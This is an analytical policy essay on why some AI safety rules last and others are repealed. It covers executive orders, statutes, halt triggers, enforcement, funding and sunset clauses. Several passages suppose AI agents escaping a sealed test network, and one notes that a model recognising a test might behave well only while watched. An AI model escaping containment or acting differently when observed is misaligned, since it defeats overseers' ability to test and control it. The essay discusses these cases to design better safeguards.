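| Anthropic's promise to pause | September 2023 | Voluntary commitment | Dropped in February 2026 | The company's new policy |
| Reporting duty in Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | Executive order | Ended in January 2025 | A new president's order |
| British and American safety institutes | November 2023 | Government decisions without a statute | Renamed in 2025, still testing models | Announcements by the responsible ministers |
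| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | Voluntary commitment | Eight of 20 companies had published no framework by November 2025 | The companies' own choice |
| Colorado's AI Act | May 2024 | State statute | Replaced before it took effect | A new state statute |
| EU AI Act, frontier duties | In force August 2024 | EU statute | Became enforceable on schedule | None |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | In force August 2024 | EU statute | Postponed by 12 to 16 months | An amending EU law |
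| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | State statute | In force since January 2026 | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | State statute | Due to take effect in January 2027 | None |
| White House accord | September 2026 | Voluntary commitment | First deadlines fall on 31 December | None |

The president ended the American reporting duty with one signature, but no single official could have repealed SB 53 or the EU's frontier duties. Legal form only partly explains which rules in the table lasted, though. The testing institutes had no statute and are still working, probably because ministers found them useful. Colorado's act and the EU's high-risk duties had statutory force, yet legislators replaced Colorado's act and postponed the EU duties before companies had to comply. Both would have imposed costs on many ordinary businesses, whereas the frontier laws mostly require a few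 rich companies to provide documents they already write.

A dozen measures are too few to support a general conclusion, and most are less than three years old. The governor who signed SB 53 is still in office. The mildest rules were the easiest to pass, so they may have survived only because nobody strongly opposed them.

### What research on other policies suggests

In *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, Sharece Thrower (2017) examined executive orders that presidents revoked between 1937 and 2013. She found that how long an order lasts depends on both its fixed features and later changes in the political climate.

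Most executive orders outlive the presidency that produced them, and presidents have revoked only about a quarter of those issued between 1937 and January 2021. The average chance of revocation in the next presidential term is about 11 per cent. It is four or five percentage points higher if the next president belongs to the other party, and about three points lower if the order dates from a time of divided government, perhaps because such orders are more moderate. Executive Order 14110 was issued under divided government, since Republicans controlled the House in 2023, and its frontier rules were mild, but it lasted less than 15 months. These averages may also understate the risk today. Trump revoked 11 of Barack Obama's orders on taking office in 2017, but 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda on his first day back in 2025.

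Orders last longer when they change something that a successor can't easily change back. Presidents have revoked about 21 per cent of orders that made such changes, for example by selling land or moving equipment, compared with 30 per cent of other orders. In 2015 Obama ordered the recall of tracked armoured vehicles and grenade launchers that the Pentagon had given to police forces. Trump revoked the order two years later, but by then the Pentagon had scrapped much of the equipment. Biden's reporting duty was easier to undo, because each new report depended on the government still wanting it. If a rule had made companies install better protection for their model weights, that protection would have stayed in place after the rule was revoked.

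Laws can also be weakened after they pass. In *Reforms at Risk*, Eric Patashnik studied what happened to American reforms in fields such as taxes, farm subsidies and airlines after Congress passed them. He argues that the reforms that last break up the old arrangement among officials and interest groups and change the politics of the subject. When Congress deregulated air fares and routes in 1978, it also scheduled the closure of the board that had controlled them. Airlines then rebuilt their networks to take advantage of deregulation, so anyone who wanted the old system back would have had to recreate the regulator and fight the airlines.

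Kelman (2008) notes in *How to sustain reforms* that Patashnik chose to study reforms made for the general public, without powerful interest groups behind them. Binding AI safety rules are mostly of this kind, since everyone might benefit a little from them, while a few developers would gain a great deal from their repeal.

### Statutes, agency heads and triggers

A statute is harder to cancel than an order, and it can also spare officials from improvising. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic cut off its Fable 5 model. Bullock calls these powers potentially legally questionable and points out that they were not designed for frontier AI and that the company got no due process. In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a statute that would let the government block unsafe models and let companies challenge those decisions in federal court (Stan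 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

Bullock thinks such a law would be worth having even under officials with little interest in using it, because the powers would be there if their interest grew. But this design is weak because it relies on officials choosing to act. Under the bill described in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, but it could also choose not to.

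Congress used to protect some regulators from a new president by giving their heads fixed terms and allowing dismissal only for causes such as neglect of duty. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court voted six to three to strike down that protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the ruling probably applies to any similar agency that issues rules for private parties, judges cases against them or takes them to court. An AI regulator with the power to stop a release would almost certainly do at least one of these. The Court kept the protection for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the central bank's distinct history, which a new AI agency would not share.

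Congress can still require Senate confirmation of an agency's members, a quorum, or a supermajority vote. The Congressional Research Service warns that such rules may stop an agency from acting quickly, or at all. If a five-member board needs four votes to halt an AI model, two members can block any halt, but if the halt starts automatically and the board needs four votes to lift it, two members can keep it in place. A president could still dismiss those members, but would need the Senate's consent to replace them.

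An automatic halt needs a trigger, a fact that brings a duty into force without anyone having to decide. The EU's compute threshold already works roughly this way. No American frontier law automatically requires a halt when a model fails a safety test, and there has been little political support for anything close to it. CSIS found that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York kept the shutdown duty from SB 1047.

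A trigger also has to define the test precisely. Suppose an AI agent has a 6 per cent chance of escaping from a sealed network in each run, independent of the other runs. Its chance of never escaping is 0.94^50, or about 4.5 per cent, in 50 runs, but 54 per cent in ten. If a law fixed the pass mark but let the developer choose the number of runs, the developer could choose ten, and the agent would pass more often than it failed. The developer would also have to report every attempt, or it could repeat the test until the agent passed by luck. And a model that recognised the test might behave well throughout, which no number of runs would reveal.

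Even a rule with a precise trigger needs someone to enforce it. In April 2024 Congress passed a law barring app stores and hosting companies from supporting TikTok after 19 January 2025 unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Supreme Court upheld the law two days before the deadline. Trump took office on 20 January and told the Attorney General not to enforce it, then kept extending that instruction through the year. The law had bipartisan support, a fixed date and penalties of $5,000 per user, but only the Attorney General could bring a case.

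### Floors and overlapping rules

A federal law that sets minimum AI rules and lets states exceed them makes it harder for one administration to stop enforcement of every rule. If a president appointed officials who ignored a federal reporting duty, California could still enforce its own. States can also act when Congress doesn't. Between 2009 and 2025 Congress never raised the federal minimum wage, but about 30 states set higher ones. Congress could still remove this protection by passing a later statute that bars states from exceeding the federal minimum.

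Overlap between the rules of different jurisdictions can also help them last. CSIS compared nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks and found four elements in all of them: a written safety framework, its publication, a risk assessment and measures to reduce the risks. A company that writes a framework for California can use much of it in the EU. Repeal in one place would therefore save the company little work, so it would have less reason to lobby for repeal.

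The shared elements mostly concern documents, however, and the stricter duties differ. The EU's code of practice gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, while SB 53 may not require a report when an agent escapes but injures nobody. CSIS also attributes the similarities partly to the same experts, companies and campaigners working on several of the texts. If those companies turned against safety frameworks, they could lobby against them in Sacramento and Brussels at the same time.

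### Other enforcers, money and allies

Private enforcement addresses the weakness of the TikTok law. The Clean Air Act, for example, lets people sue a polluter after giving 60 days' notice, unless officials have already taken the case to court. A president can tell the Justice Department to drop a case but can't order a state attorney general or a hospital that has been harmed to do so. SB 53 and the RAISE Act rely on their states' attorneys general to seek penalties, and neither lets the public sue over a violation.

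Lawsuits are much better at punishing harm than at preventing it. Federal courts generally require a plaintiff to show a concrete injury, and an unreleased model has usually injured no one. State courts can be more flexible, but a broad right to sue might attract weak cases that a small developer would pay to settle. Congress can also take the right away. In 2005 it barred many lawsuits against gun makers and required courts to dismiss those already pending.

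Opponents of a law can cut its funding more easily than they can change its text. The June 2026 draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have authorised a much larger budget for CAISI and let it pay technical experts above the normal federal scale, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have had to provide the money in its budget bills. Stuart Kasdin, whose research the Niskanen Center discussed in an interview, finds that programmes survive better when they work through the tax code or entitlements, which don't need a new vote each year.

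Fees on large developers could give a regulator similar security, though it might then hesitate to offend the companies that paid for it. Fees also would not protect a regulator whose director did not want the money. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its funds from the Federal Reserve so that it does not depend on yearly budgets, but in 2025 its acting director declined to request the next instalment, and Congress cut the maximum it could draw by almost half.

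The strongest protection for AI rules may be a group that would lose something if they were repealed. Patashnik and Zelizer write that President Lyndon Johnson was confident older Americans would mobilise to protect Medicare, their new health insurance, once they had it. Safety rules have no obvious equivalent, because nobody notices a prevented catastrophe the way a retired person notices a hospital bill that Medicare has paid.

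Auditors could become part of the missing constituency, because a law that requires audits creates firms whose income depends on it. But those firms do not yet exist to defend the requirement while legislators are negotiating it. California's legislature added mandatory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it, and New York dropped a similar requirement from the RAISE Act, though Illinois kept its version. Auditors may also push harder for frequent audits than for strict ones, especially if developers choose and pay them.

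Whistleblowers are too few and scattered to lobby like an industry, but they can give evidence to other enforcers. Bullock objected that the June draft protected only employees who reported a violation of federal law. He preferred a bill by Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, which also covers reports of a "substantial and specific" danger. This wider coverage matters most for a new technology, because an engineer may see a danger that no law yet forbids.

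### One halt rule, written twice

Suppose the government requires developers to test an AI agent in 50 runs on a sealed network before deploying it. If the agent escaped even once, the developer would have to fix the fault and the agent would have to pass 50 new runs before deployment. The company whose network-maintenance agent escaped three times in 50 runs would have to cancel its launch.

First, a president issues the rule as an executive order. Congress has given presidents no general power to license AI, so the order would have to rely on another statute, and a court might reject it. This scenario assumes the courts accept it.

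Then Congress passes the same rule as a statute. The halt begins as soon as an agent fails the test, and the company must report every run. The law sets a minimum difficulty for the test, lets states adopt stricter tests, and lets state attorneys general and anyone at risk of injury seek an injunction. It also protects employees who reveal a hidden failure.

| What a hostile government wants to do | Under the executive order | Under the statute |
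|---|---|---|
| Repeal the rule | The president signs a new order | Congress passes a repeal, usually with 60 votes to end debate in the Senate |
| Stop enforcing it | Officials ignore violations, and the order gives nobody else a right to sue | Federal officials ignore violations, but states and private parties can sue |
| Make the test easier | Officials issue a new test | The agency goes through rulemaking and can't go below the statutory minimum |
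| Replace the officials in charge | The president appoints others | The president appoints others, but the halt doesn't need their approval |
| Cut the budget | Fewer officials check results | Fewer officials check results, though the duty to halt remains |
| Disable state rules | The president needs a court or Congress | Congress changes the floor into a ceiling |

A new president could cancel the order, and the company could launch the same day. Under the statute, the president's quickest move would be to announce that the Justice Department would bring no cases. The company might still hesitate, because federal officials generally have five years to seek a civil penalty and the next administration could sue over the launch. Apple and Google kept TikTok out of their app stores for almost four weeks after Trump first told the Justice Department not to enforce the ban, and restored it only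 after the Attorney General assured them they would not be penalized.

If the company did launch, California's attorney general could ask a judge to stop it. The federal government's lawyers might side with the company and argue that no one was entitled to sue because the three escapes from a test network had hurt nobody. That argument could succeed in a federal court, so the statute should also let state courts hear such cases. A judge would still have to act within days, because the launch could go ahead while the parties argued over who could sue.

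Concealment would defeat the statute more easily than repeal would. If the company reported 50 clean runs and left out three others, and the testing agency had lost most of its staff, an outsider would have no reason to sue. The protection for employees would then matter more than the 60 votes in the Senate, because somebody in the company would have to disclose what happened in the three missing runs.

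The Senate rules that would protect the statute also make it hard to pass, and each added protection gives opponents another reason to vote against it. Supporters might therefore have to choose between passing a halt now that is easy to reverse and holding out for a durable one that never becomes law.

### Locked-in mistakes

People who write a durable rule may be wrong. In 1958 Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. Safety advocates might want a similar trigger for AI, and this one has outlasted a dozen presidents. In January 2025 it led the US Food and Drug Administration to ban the dye Red No. 3 because of tumours in rats, although the agency said the dye did not cause cancer in humans the way it did in rats. A halt rule based on sealed networks could become just as outdated if developers found safer ways to contain agents, or if dangerous agents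 learned to pass the rule's test.

The democratic objection is that today's legislators have no right to bind tomorrow's. One Congress can't legally stop the next from repealing its statutes, so the rule in the example isn't permanent. But a minority of senators can block repeal, so a majority elected to remove the rule might fail. The same minority can also block a rule that most voters want, which has been the more common problem for AI legislation so far. A developer that publishes a dangerous model's weights constrains later majorities more than the rule does, because no vote can recall the copies.

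That reply justifies making a halt hard to repeal only if the danger is serious. It is a much weaker argument for protecting a filing requirement that has become useless but survives because auditors earn money from it. An interest group's ability to preserve a rule is not evidence that the rule works.

Review clauses offer a mild remedy. From 2027, California's SB 53 requires a state department to assess each year whether the law's main definitions need updating and to send recommendations to the legislature. Legislators learn about outdated definitions without having to reopen the rest of the law, but they can ignore the recommendations.

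A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. This forces them to decide whether to keep the law, and it shifts the burden of winning a vote from the law's opponents to its supporters. Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years in 1994 and let the ban expire in 2004. A law that helps companies share information about cyberattacks had support in both parties, but it lapsed for about six weeks in the autumn of 2025 because Congress had not agreed on a budget bill that would have extended it.

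If a safety duty must be renewed every three years, and each renewal has an assumed 70 per cent chance of passing, the duty has about a 34 per cent chance of surviving three renewals (0.7^3). A permanent duty with an assumed 10 per cent chance of repeal in each three-year period has about a 73 per cent chance of surviving three periods (0.9^3). A sunset clause makes more sense for a ban on state laws, because the states recover their powers when it expires unless Congress acts.

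If a law's thresholds can be updated, officials can correct a number while leaving the legal duty in place. An early version of SB 53 would have had the attorney general report dangerous smaller developers to the legislature, which would then have had to pass a law to cover them. CSIS calls this slower but more democratic than the EU's method, which lets officials designate a model directly.

Flexibility also lets a hostile official quietly exempt the models a rule was meant to cover. In May 2026, according to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI tracked three models trained with more than 10^26 operations and about 15 trained with between 10^25 and 10^26. An official who could raise an American threshold from 10^26 to 10^27 might have exempted all three without repealing the duty. A legislature could let officials add a model quickly but require published evidence and a public comment period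 before they removed one. Some harmless models would then stay under the rule for months longer than necessary, and their developers could fairly complain.
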